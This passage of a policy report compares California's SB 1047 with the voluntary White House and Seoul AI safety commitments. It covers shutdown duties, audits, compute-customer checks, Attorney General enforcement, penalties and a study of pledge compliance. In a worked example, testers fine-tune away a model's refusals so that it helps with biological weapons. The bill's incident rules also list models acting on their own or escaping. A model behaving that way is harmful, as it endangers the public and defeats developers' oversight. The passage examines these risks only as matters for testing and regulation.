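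The final definition lists fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, it excludes a copy retrained for $2.50. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and thezvi assumed that the original developer remained responsible for cheap fine-tunes. The developer's tests would have had to consider them anyway, because the bill's definition of post-training modification has no minimum cost. But a court might have had to decide how far the developer's other duties extended to them.

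#### "Unreasonable" risk

At Seoul, companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The bill prohibited developers from using or releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, with an exception for training and evaluation. The earlier version that reached the Assembly committee had used the phrase "refrain from" for releasing such models. Committee staff found that "refrain" can mean resisting a passing impulse, and worried that the bill only required developers to try their best. The amended text used "shall not" instead.

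In Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, a critic argued that SB 1047 went far beyond the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, which imposed disclosure requirements but did not regulate models' capabilities or distribution. That may be a fair contrast with other governments' rules, but the objection is weaker from a company that signed the Seoul commitments, because it had already accepted in principle that some models are too dangerous to distribute.

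The signatories had not agreed to let anyone else decide which models were too risky to release. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which gives engineers little guidance. The related standard of reasonable care, as thezvi put it, means "whatever judges and juries decide it means". Under the bill, a company could no longer have cleared a model for release by setting a high threshold and staying under it.

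The bill's test was not always stricter than the companies' own. The bill set a high threshold for critical harm, whereas OpenAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that gave someone with basic training meaningfully better help with a biological threat. A model could conceivably fail OpenAI's test without posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

The Seoul promise also covers development. The bill's prohibition did not apply to training, although developers had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

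The August amendments also lowered the standard. Developers had been required to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models did not pose unreasonable risks, but the amended bill required only reasonable care. Brookings judged that the change probably meant less rigor on safety but more legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

### Duties no company had promised

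"Full shutdown" meant stopping a covered model's training and stopping every copy, modified or not, that the developer controlled. The developer had to be able to do this before training began, and had to describe in its protocol when it would do so. Neither set of pledges contains anything similar. The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks included conditions for halting development or delaying a release, but a company can pause work on its next model without being able to switch off one already running.

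In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called safety evaluation and shutdown core provisions of the bill. He said OpenAI had "repeatedly committed to perform these safety evaluations" but, as in his July letter, did not count shutdown among the promises.

The shutdown duty caused much of the alarm among supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that developers would be unlikely to build on a model that might stop working. Her reading had some basis in the June amendments. According to Brookings, they limited the duty to modified and unmodified copies "controlled by a developer", but also applied it to "a covered model" with no such limit. The final text applied the limit to both, so the duty did not cover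 a copy that someone had downloaded and ran independently. In thezvi's view, this was a special exemption for open models, and a worrying one, since nobody can recall every copy in an emergency.

Li's concern would still have applied to businesses that used a model through its developer's servers, because a shutdown would have cut them off. The bill required developers to consider, as appropriate, whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but it gave ordinary customers no similar protection.

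The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, to that model. This overlaps a little with the White House pledge on watermarks, under which the mark should identify the service or model that made a recording or image. A watermark helps viewers recognize a synthetic video, while attribution under the bill would have helped investigators establish, for instance, which company's model had carried out a cyberattack, where a mark on audio or images would not help. The duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", and thezvi stressed that it did not require perfect attribution.

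SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and reported on the developer's compliance, any failures, and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge had real power. The developer would then have published the report with redactions. A company that signed the Seoul commitments can meet them without involving any outsiders.

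The audit rule changed over the summer. The version that reached the Assembly committee would have had the state set up an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. The committee's amendments would have required audits from 2028 and barred developers from releasing a model without a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor. The final text moved the start date up to 2026 but dropped the certificate, so a bad audit alone would not have kept a model off the market. Even thezvi, who dismissed most complaints about the bill's burdens, called the audit the first requirement that someone might reasonably see as a real additional cost.

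The remaining addition concerned operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would need about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach the 10^26 operations in the definition of a covered model. When a customer used enough computing power to train one, the operator had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details
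- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster
- be able to shut down any resources that were training or running the customer's models

The bill would have required companies that rent out computing power to check their customers, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The pledges include no such commitment, even though signatories such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power on a huge scale. The bill would have bound those companies both as developers and as suppliers to other developers. The main objection thezvi had heard to the provision was that such checks are a federal task. He replied that the federal government was making them only under Biden's executive order, which he thought had about a 50% chance of disappearing within months.

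### What the bill left out

Most of the White House pledges under the heading of trust have no equivalent in SB 1047. The bill did not require developers to watermark AI-made audio or images, report publicly on what their models do well and badly, study bias, discrimination or privacy, or work on problems such as climate change and cancer. It also did not require bounties or prizes for outsiders who find flaws, although it gave employees and contractors a way to raise concerns. The companies had promised to join a forum for developing shared safety standards, but the bill required developers only to consider industry best practices and official guidance.

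These omissions follow from the bill's focus on catastrophe. A biased hiring tool can do a lot of damage and still fall far short of the bill's definition of critical harm. Another California bill that summer, AB 3211, addressed watermarking, and thezvi considered it far more harmful than SB 1047. A company could have complied with SB 1047 while abandoning about half of what it had promised the White House.

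### Who was bound

By the time Newsom vetoed the bill, 23 companies had signed one or both sets of pledges. The pledges were not legally binding, but they applied to any sufficiently advanced model, regardless of where the company was based or how little the model cost to develop.

The bill defined a "developer" as any person who trained a covered model, or who fine-tuned one past the thresholds, rather than listing companies. "Person" included individuals, companies and other non-governmental groups. A company's duties as a developer would have depended on the models it trained or fine-tuned, whether or not it had signed the voluntary commitments. A signatory whose best model cost $60 million to train, for example, would have had none. The requirements would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract.

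Wiener repeatedly told critics that the bill applied to developers doing business in California, wherever they had their headquarters. Pirate Wires' *California's Controversial AI Bill*, a hostile guide, called this a "long-arm statute", meaning a law that reaches people outside the state. But the bill's definitions of "developer" and "person" don't include that condition. The closest the bill comes is its definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect in California. That affects which cyberattacks count as critical harms, but not who has to comply. SB 53, California's later frontier AI law, takes a similar approach. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that it defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

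One of thezvi's readers asked what would happen if Elon Musk trained a model in Texas, through a Texas corporation with no employees in California. The reader guessed that California could ban sales of the model within the state but wondered whether it had any further power over the company. The bill's wording does not settle this. Wiener's condition makes most sense as a prediction about how far courts would let California enforce the law, since the Constitution limits a state's power over conduct outside its borders.

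People disagree about how strict those limits are. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation objected to state laws on frontier model development in general. The Supreme Court had allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, but the essay argued that AI is different. Farmers can afford to build new pens for the Californian market, but a developer cannot sensibly train one frontier model for California and another for everybody else. If courts accepted that argument, a developer outside the state might have escaped the bill's duties even while selling to Californians. The argument would have made little difference to signatories based in California.

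### A $150 million model, step by step

Suppose a Californian company that had signed both sets of pledges was planning a new model in January 2026, with SB 1047 in force. Training the model would take 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $150 million.

1. The company works out whether the bill applies. It does, because the plan exceeds both 10^26 operations and $100 million at average cloud prices. If the model needed only 8 × 10^25 operations, it would not be covered, whatever it cost. The pledges involve no such calculation, since they depend on how a model's abilities compare with those of others.
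2. It rents a computing cluster. The operator records who the company is and how it is paying, and assesses whether it intends to train a covered model. Neither side had promised this.
3. It secures the project by restricting access to the weights and watching for insiders. It promised the White House as much in 2023, but preparing for an attack by a foreign intelligence service goes beyond that promise.
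4. It writes and publishes its protocol and puts a senior executive in charge. The company agreed at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, so it should have a document to adapt. It now has to replace any loose wording with rules that a stranger could check.
5. It sets up a way to shut the model down and describes in the protocol when it would do so. This is new.
6. It trains the model. The bill adds little at this stage beyond following the protocol and keeping the security measures in place. The Seoul text calls for risk assessment during training "as appropriate", so here the pledge may ask for slightly more.
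7. Training ends, and the company's engineers want to start using the model to write software. Under the bill they have to wait for the critical-harm assessment and safeguards. The White House red-teaming pledge would not have held them up, because there has been no public release.
8. Testers ask the model for help in making a biological weapon, and it refuses. They then fine-tune a copy to remove the refusals, and this copy gives a novice substantial help that is not publicly available. The company had promised red-teaming. It had not explicitly promised to test altered copies, or to keep records that would let someone else repeat the experiment.
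9. The company decides how to release the model. Under the Seoul commitments it compares the results with its own threshold, and if that threshold concerns only the model with its safeguards on, the company can publish the weights without breaking its word. Under the bill, publishing them would probably be unlawful, since anyone could repeat what the testers did. Offering the model only through the company's own servers, with no way for customers to fine-tune it, might well be lawful.
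10. It releases the model through its servers and keeps logs so that people can trace harmful actions back to it. This is new, as is the statement of compliance it sends to the Attorney General within 30 days. The company still owes the public a report on the model's capabilities and limitations, but only under its White House pledge.
11. It hires an auditor that year and every year afterwards, and reviews its protocol annually. The Seoul commitments already call for continuous review of internal governance. The audit is new.

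### Which kind of codification the text supports

"Codifies" describes only part of SB 1047 if it means giving the companies' promises legal force. Even apart from its lawsuits, penalties and reports to the state, the bill required shutdown capability, attribution, annual audits and checks on cluster customers, none of which the pledges had required. The word fits best for a Seoul signatory's duties on testing and security. It fits much less well for the seven companies, including Apple and Nvidia, that had signed only the White House pledges before the veto, because those pledges did not commit them to a written framework or to withholding a dangerous model.

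The sponsors argued that the bill made vague promises precise, and they were right about procedure. A company could tell from the text what its protocol had to contain, how long to keep its test records and when to publish changes. But the bill was no more precise than the pledges about how much danger is too much. A well-written company threshold would give engineers clearer guidance than the word "unreasonable". The important change was that the company would no longer have made the final decision on that question. Brookings also thought that the bill largely clarified what reasonable care means for frontier developers. On that view, it mainly spelled out a duty they already had under tort law, whether or not they had made any pledges.

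The bill's text best supports the reading that it codified the pledges as a common minimum, since it covered anyone who trained a large enough model, whether or not they had signed the pledges. Yoshua Bengio's comments fit this reading. Andrews reported that he likened the bill's safety requirements to the White House commitments and described basic testing as a floor that many of the affected companies should be able to meet. But the bill required more than testing, and a signatory that had kept every promise would still have needed a shutdown procedure, and probably a more exact protocol, before it could lawfully start training.

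## What legal enforcement and the Attorney General added

A company that broke one of its pledges in 2024 mainly risked its reputation. Journalists, customers and its own staff could hold the broken promise against it, and officials might be slower to trust it if it asked to regulate itself again. But most of the White House pledges gave outsiders no way to check compliance, so a company risked little by quietly cutting back its testing.

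### Suing over a broken pledge

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the White House announcement included no way to enforce the pledges. But it added that by making their promises in public, the companies may have exposed themselves to enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a promise to consumers may be deceiving them.

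Another law firm, Kelley Drye, made the case at more length four days after the announcement, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* (2023). Senior people from all seven companies had affirmed the pledges at the White House, and some companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC already acts against companies that break promises in privacy policies, terms of service or blog posts. It has also brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two defunct voluntary programs for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Vague wording is only a partial defense, because the agency considers the overall impression a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer.

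Kelley Drye thought at least the pledges on testing and public reporting were specific enough to enforce immediately. It also noted that the states have "virtually identical authority" under their own consumer laws, so California's Attorney General could in principle have sued over a broken pledge without SB 1047.

Furchtgott-Roth and Arner's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation* cites a Washington Post report in which an unnamed FTC official suggested that departures from the pledges might count as deceptive. They found the suggestion astonishing because they doubted that the companies had really volunteered. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* welcomed the same prospect and listed it as the first of its three reasons.

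The strength of such a claim would have depended on how specific the promise was. A company that had promised independent red-teaming and then released a major new model without any would have had trouble explaining itself. A claim that a company had failed to "prioritize" research would have had almost no chance. Kelley Drye conceded that the pledges left room for interpretation and that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, which are weak evidence of how a court would rule. The precedents also come from privacy and advertising. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot to draft emails may never have heard of a promise to test for biological weapons, and so would have a harder time claiming that it misled them.

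Enforcement also depends heavily on who runs the FTC. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency still polices deceptive claims about AI, in line with a federal plan to limit enforcement theories that might impede innovation. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that distort their AI systems' outputs for undisclosed purposes. A broken promise about safety testing could still count as deception, but it is quite different from the conduct that statement addresses.

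Even if the FTC enforced deception law vigorously, the law would reach only a mismatch between what a company tells people and what it does. A company can end the mismatch by announcing that it no longer follows the pledge, and a company that never made the pledge deceives no one by not following it. SB 1047's duties would have applied to both companies.

### What the Attorney General would have seen

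SB 1047 gave the Attorney General several ways to get the information needed to enforce safety rules. A developer had to send in redacted versions of its protocol and annual audit report, and provide the full versions on request. The bill exempted both documents from California's public records law, so a competitor could not have obtained them from the state through a records request. The exemption did not cover developers' annual statements or incident reports.

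The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual statement. It had to cover the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, the result of the pre-release assessment, and how the officer had verified compliance, including which materials the officer had reviewed. It also had to assess the risk that the company could follow its protocol and still fail to prevent a critical harm. An executive would therefore have had to put the company's own doubts in writing every year, in a document that could be used in a lawsuit.

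Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The clock started when they learned of the incident, or when they knew enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm through one of the following:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- the theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
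- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm

A chatbot ignoring an instruction would not normally have counted as a reportable incident, because that does not make mass casualties more likely. The definition does not require the developer to be at fault, although thezvi thought it did, so a company with excellent security would still have had to report the theft if a foreign intelligence service stole its weights.

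#### Employees who report dangers

Much important information about AI risks never reaches a formal report, and employees are often the first to know it. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at the start of *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), their analysis of the bill's June version.

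Under the final text, developers of covered models and their contractors could not use contracts or retaliation to stop an employee from going to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking its safety duties or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the company had broken no law. "Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risks.

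Developers also had to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made each report. Every quarter, they had to share the reports and their responses with officers and directors not implicated in them. The Attorney General could publish a complaint, with redactions, if that served the public interest.

Suppose an engineer at a company that signed the Seoul commitments learns that managers have skipped a test required by the company's safety framework. Under the pledge alone, the engineer can complain internally or talk to a journalist, but may lose their job for it. SB 1047 would have given the engineer a public official to report to and legal protection for doing so.

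### Suits and penalties

Section 22606 of the bill allowed the Attorney General to bring a civil action for a violation and ask a court for:

- a civil penalty, if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or was an imminent risk or threat to public safety
- an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, or a declaration of what the law requires
- monetary damages, and punitive damages under the state's ordinary rules
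- attorney's fees and costs
- any other relief the court considered appropriate

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking its safety duties, although an employee harmed by a violation of the whistleblower rules could ask a court for an injunction.

The maximum penalty depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. It was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for any later one. For a model that took $150 million of computing to train, the sums are:

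- first violation: 10% × $150 million = up to $15 million
- later violation: 30% × $150 million = up to $45 million

The penalty calculation used average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, so a company with its own data centers could not have lowered the penalty by showing that it paid less. Salaries and the cost of data did not count. The bill did not explain how to count violations, so if a company skipped two required tests on the same model, a court might have had to decide whether the second was a "subsequent" violation, penalized at three times the rate.

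These sums are large for most companies but small compared with the harm the bill was meant to prevent. A $15 million penalty is 3% of $500 million, the amount of damage at which the bill counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm. After a disaster, court-awarded damages, which the bill did not cap, would have been the greater threat to a company.

If the company with the $150 million model failed to hire an auditor, but its model was safe and hurt nobody, the Attorney General could ask a court to order an audit but could not recover a penalty. If the company instead published the model's weights after its own testers had shown that a cheaply modified copy gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, the Attorney General could argue that the release was an imminent threat to public safety and seek a penalty of up to $15 million, even before anyone was hurt.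 If somebody then used the model in an attack, the company could owe damages too.

Operators of computing clusters faced much smaller fines for failing to check their customers, up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. Even the ceiling would have been modest for a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft. Auditors faced the same scale of fines. The penalty clause singles out paragraph 6 of the audit rules, which tells developers to publish the audit report. This was evidently a drafting error for paragraph 7, which forbids auditors to knowingly misrepresent anything important. The error would probably have made little difference, because auditors were also liable for intentional or reckless violations of the other paragraphs.

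The bill also restricted some ways of escaping liability. A developer could not use its terms of service to waive liability for a violation or shift it to customers. A court was to hold affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law allowed, if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and that structure would frustrate recovery.

### How a company's protocol became evidence

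Many disputes under the bill would have come down to whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Section 22606(b) listed four things that were relevant to that question:

1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
2. how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it
3. whether the protocol and the way the company carried it out were "inferior, comparable, or superior" to what rivals with similarly powerful models had done
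4. how well and how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm

A company whose protocol requires testers to try removing a model's safeguards before release might skip that step to meet a launch date. If the protocol were only a voluntary framework, the company would have broken a promise. Under the bill, the Attorney General could have shown a court the protocol and the gap in the test records, and the company would have had to explain why it did less than it had thought necessary.

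A company might have responded by promising less, since a short, undemanding protocol is easy to follow. That would have helped on the second factor but hurt on the first and third. The Attorney General could have compared the company's protocol with those its competitors published, and requested the competitors' full versions. One careful company could therefore have raised the standard for the others. If two leading developers tested modified copies of their models and a third did not, the third would have needed a good reason.

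The comparison works less well if every developer is equally lax, because a lax protocol then counts as "comparable". But the bill made the four factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found the whole industry careless. The same phrase could also have helped a developer that departed from its protocol for a sensible reason.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company is the final judge of its own thresholds and safeguards. SB 1047 would also have let companies make their own judgments first, since no official would have had to approve a protocol or a release. *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener's letter of 1 July, emphasized that developers would need no license. But if the Attorney General sued, a court would have decided whether those judgments met the legal standard, and a company could have lost even if it sincerely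 believed its safeguards were adequate.

### What changed in August 2024

Legislators finalized most of these provisions late in the process. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments on 15 August by 11 votes to 3. LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, records further amendments on 22 August, six days before the Assembly passed the bill. Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

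| | June version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Annual filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement |
| Where it went | Frontier Model Division, a new state office | Attorney General |
| Developer's standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care, with four listed factors |
| Civil penalties | No stated need for harm or danger | Harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
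| Injunctions | Harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | No stated need for harm or danger |

The perjury provision caused the most alarm. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener replied in his July letter that perjury requires an intentional lie, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. He was right about the law, but the amendments removed the provision. The final text contained a fine for auditors who misrepresented their findings, but no separate fine for a developer that lied in its annual statement.

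California Senate Judiciary Committee staff explained in April that the Frontier Model Division would review developers' certifications, publish anonymized incident reports and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would not have brought lawsuits itself, so *California SB 1047* (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024) overstates its role in saying that it would have enforced the bill. Removing the division still deprived the state of an office dedicated to reading these documents, and of the fees that were to pay for it. The bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the computing thresholds, and now sent compliance statements and incident reports straight to the Attorney General's office.

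The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" also affected how a lawsuit would proceed. The June version specified only that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Reasonable care was a familiar standard, and courts would have the four factors to consider when applying it.

### Could the Attorney General sue only after a catastrophe?

The technology ethicist Carissa Véliz criticized the amendments, writing that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices "before a catastrophic event occurs". The AI commentator Gary Marcus quoted her in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* and agreed that the bill had become a tool for use after "something really bad happens". Eleveld and Jaisimha, who also criticized the amendments, compared the amended bill to holding an oil company accountable for negligent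 drilling only after a spill.

Under the final text of SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued before any harm occurred. Section 22606 allowed a civil action for "a violation of this chapter", with no mention of harm. Only the paragraph on civil penalties required harm or an imminent risk. Injunctions were listed separately, without that condition, so if a developer started training without a protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a court that week to order it to stop.

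A violation of SB 1047 could have led to a penalty even if it injured only one person or damaged some property, though the duty it broke would usually have concerned much larger dangers.

Other readers noticed at least part of this. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reported that the amendments limited civil actions to cases of harm, imminent risk or interference with whistleblowers, but added that the Attorney General could seek injunctive relief. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, described only the civil penalties as confined to limited circumstances. thezvi, who read the August text line by line, concluded that a developer who failed to take reasonable care but caused no harm would face "only injunctive relief".

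The critics still had a point about financial penalties. In the June version, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the Attorney General could recover a civil penalty without showing harm or danger. After the August amendments, a company that broke a rule without hurting or imminently endangering anyone faced at most a court order and the state's legal costs. Some companies would have accepted that risk, but they would have had much more reason to comply once a court issued an order, because defying it can be punished as contempt.

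An injunction also has to come in time. A court could have stopped a company from training a model or selling access to it, but it could have done very little about weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

#### Wiener's own account

In his July letter, Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to evaluate a model or take steps against catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs". He meant this as reassurance, but critics later described the bill in almost the same terms.

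That was wrong when he wrote it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, published less than two weeks earlier, described injunctions, damages and shutdown orders as available in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It did not make civil penalties depend on either harm or such a risk. The Attorney General could also enforce duties beyond evaluation and mitigation, such as those on cybersecurity and incident reports.

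Wiener may have been describing the cases he expected the state to bring. Ari Kagan, a consultant who worked with him on the bill, told a meeting of startups that the Attorney General would look into only "extraordinarily important cases", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. That was a reasonable forecast, but "if and only if" describes legal power, and a developer's lawyers could not have relied on it.

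### Was this new liability?

Wiener's letter also argued that the liability the bill created was "profoundly smaller" than what developers already faced. Tort law lets any injured person sue over any model, whereas only the Attorney General could have sued under SB 1047, and only over the largest models.

Andreessen Horowitz answered on 2 August in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The letter, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed the July version of the bill, before the last amendments. The firm argued that existing liability is narrower than Wiener suggested, because contracts between developers and users govern most use of software. When a contract covers the relationship, California courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses.

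SB 1047, by contrast, would have imposed many duties that a company could break without injuring anybody. The firm objected to penalties of 10% and 30% of computing costs and to court orders to shut down or delete a model, calling them "extraordinary remedies" that went well beyond tort law. If a model were shut down or deleted, startups that had built products on it could lose access overnight. The firm also pointed out that even strict product liability begins only when a company sells or distributes a defective product, while the bill would have regulated developers that had released nothing.

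Developers arguably already owe a duty of care under existing law. The Senate Judiciary staff noted in April that California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told Marcus that the bill mostly clarified liability that probably existed already. He thought the clarification was valuable because tort law cannot deter people who do not know it applies to them. thezvi said that a company that carelessly caused a critical harm would get sued under existing law and would probably "lose big".

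Each side was right about a different part of the bill. The tort-law reply is strong for damages after a disaster. The firm's point about contracts concerns purely financial losses between parties to an agreement, and the victims of a biological attack would have physical injuries and no contract with the developer. The contract point is stronger when a business customer loses money because of a model it pays to use. The bill would have weakened that defense in a suit by the Attorney General by voiding contract terms that waived or shifted liability for a violation.

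Andreessen Horowitz was right that enforcement before any injury was new. Tort law does not normally let a state official demand a company's internal safety plan or penalize the company over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Wiener's comparison was also misleading because, although the new liability may have been narrower than the old, the bill stated that its duties were in addition to those under other laws. A developer would therefore have faced the Attorney General as well as any private lawsuits.

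#### Would lawyers dilute the disclosures?

Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that the annual filing would become useless. An officer who had to certify the "nature and magnitude" of possible harms would be making judgment calls under threat of prosecution. Lawyers would advise the officer to list every conceivable risk, and important warnings would get lost among trivial ones. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which more disclosure, beyond a certain point, was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

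This worry is plausible, and the risk sections of companies' annual reports show the same problem. Removing the threat of perjury made it less severe, but companies still had an incentive to pad the filing because the quality of their documentation counted toward reasonable care. However, a long list of risks would not have met the requirement to report the outcome of the pre-release assessment and explain how the officer had checked compliance. The developer also had to keep detailed test records, and if those showed that a test had plainly gone badly, a padded statement would have been a poor defense in a lawsuit.

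### The complaint that too little was left

Supporters of stricter rules thought the final bill gave companies too much leeway. Eleveld and Jaisimha, who run the nonprofit Transparency Coalition, wrote that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They also feared that lawmakers would think they had dealt with AI and not return to it.

Marcus worried most about the reasonable care standard. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford excellent lawyers, and he expected them to "make mincemeat" of it. A case might take years, so a company racing its competitors could decide to release a doubtful model and let its lawyers deal with the consequences later.

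The penalties give some support to this. They were based on the cost of training, so they did not rise with the profits from a release or the number of people it endangered. A company expecting to earn billions from a model would have been unlikely to delay it to avoid a $15 million fine. Uncapped damages would have been a stronger deterrent, but only up to what the company could pay, and a disaster of the size the bill was meant to prevent might cost more than the company was worth.

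Marcus still wanted Newsom to sign the bill. He valued its whistleblower protections and thought companies might take more care once they knew a court could examine their protocols and internal investigations. According to thezvi, the bill mainly added transparency to existing law. Outsiders could read and criticize a company's plan, and if public pressure failed and the danger was serious enough, the Attorney General could ask for an injunction.

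That depends on the Attorney General's office having staff who can tell a good protocol from a bad one. Kagan cited the office's "very limited capacity" to reassure startups, and the August amendments then removed the division that was supposed to advise it. The four factors, the audits and the reports from employees would have made the office's work easier. But the bill did not require anyone there to read a protocol when it arrived, so a weak one could have gone unchallenged until an auditor, an employee or an accident exposed it.

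## Whether companies kept their voluntary promises

The most thorough check on the White House pledges appeared in 2025. Wang and colleagues broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the pledges, and scored all 16 signatories on every one. A company earned a point if it had published enough to show that it was doing what the indicator described. The researchers counted only material that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

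Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, before the whole team settled the rest. They named the pledges' ambiguous wording as a main source of disagreement. A company can therefore sincerely believe it has kept a promise that an outsider thinks it has broken.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspected that the pledges suited the first group's business better.

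| Pledge | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed tests in every listed risk area |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed non-public sharing with government |
| Weight security | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies at zero |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies at zero |
| Marking AI-made content | 92% | Many companies made no audio or images to mark |
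| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

Weight security has two average scores because the study is inconsistent about Palantir. The introduction gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies, including Palantir, at zero. The detailed score sheet gives Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight either way.

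Red-teaming is the commitment most relevant to SB 1047, because Wiener's argument relied heavily on the companies' promise to test. Seven of the 16 companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming, and eight had published evidence of external red-teaming.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not prove that the company broke its promise, because only the reporting pledge required companies to publish anything. A company could run an excellent programme for catching insider threats and still score zero because it kept the details private, which would be reasonable if they might help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but noted that at least one company had met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

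Some companies scored zero on pledges that barely applied to them, such as the pledge to secure model weights, which included signatories that mostly do not develop models. Meta's zero on weight security is also hard to interpret, because the company had published the weights of some of its leading models and the pledge did not cover those weights.

Some companies also scored higher because a pledge did not apply to them. Companies that made no audio or images got full credit for marking AI-made content. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. The researchers were also generous where a pledge was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum because they belonged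 to a US government consortium on AI safety.

The study comes closest to finding actual breaches in public reporting, because there the companies had promised to publish. Eleven companies did not earn the point for publishing safety evaluations. Two of these, Inflection and Microsoft, were July signatories, whose pledge covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, and they may never have released one. The eight September signatories, none of which earned the point, have less of an excuse because their pledge covered any model that beat their own previous best. Any of them that released a significantly better model in 2024 without reporting on its safety probably broke its pledge.

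A high score doesn't prove that the pledges worked either, because a company might have done the same things without them. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but they also do that to advertise their models. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether the pledge had changed what they did.

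### The February 2025 deadline

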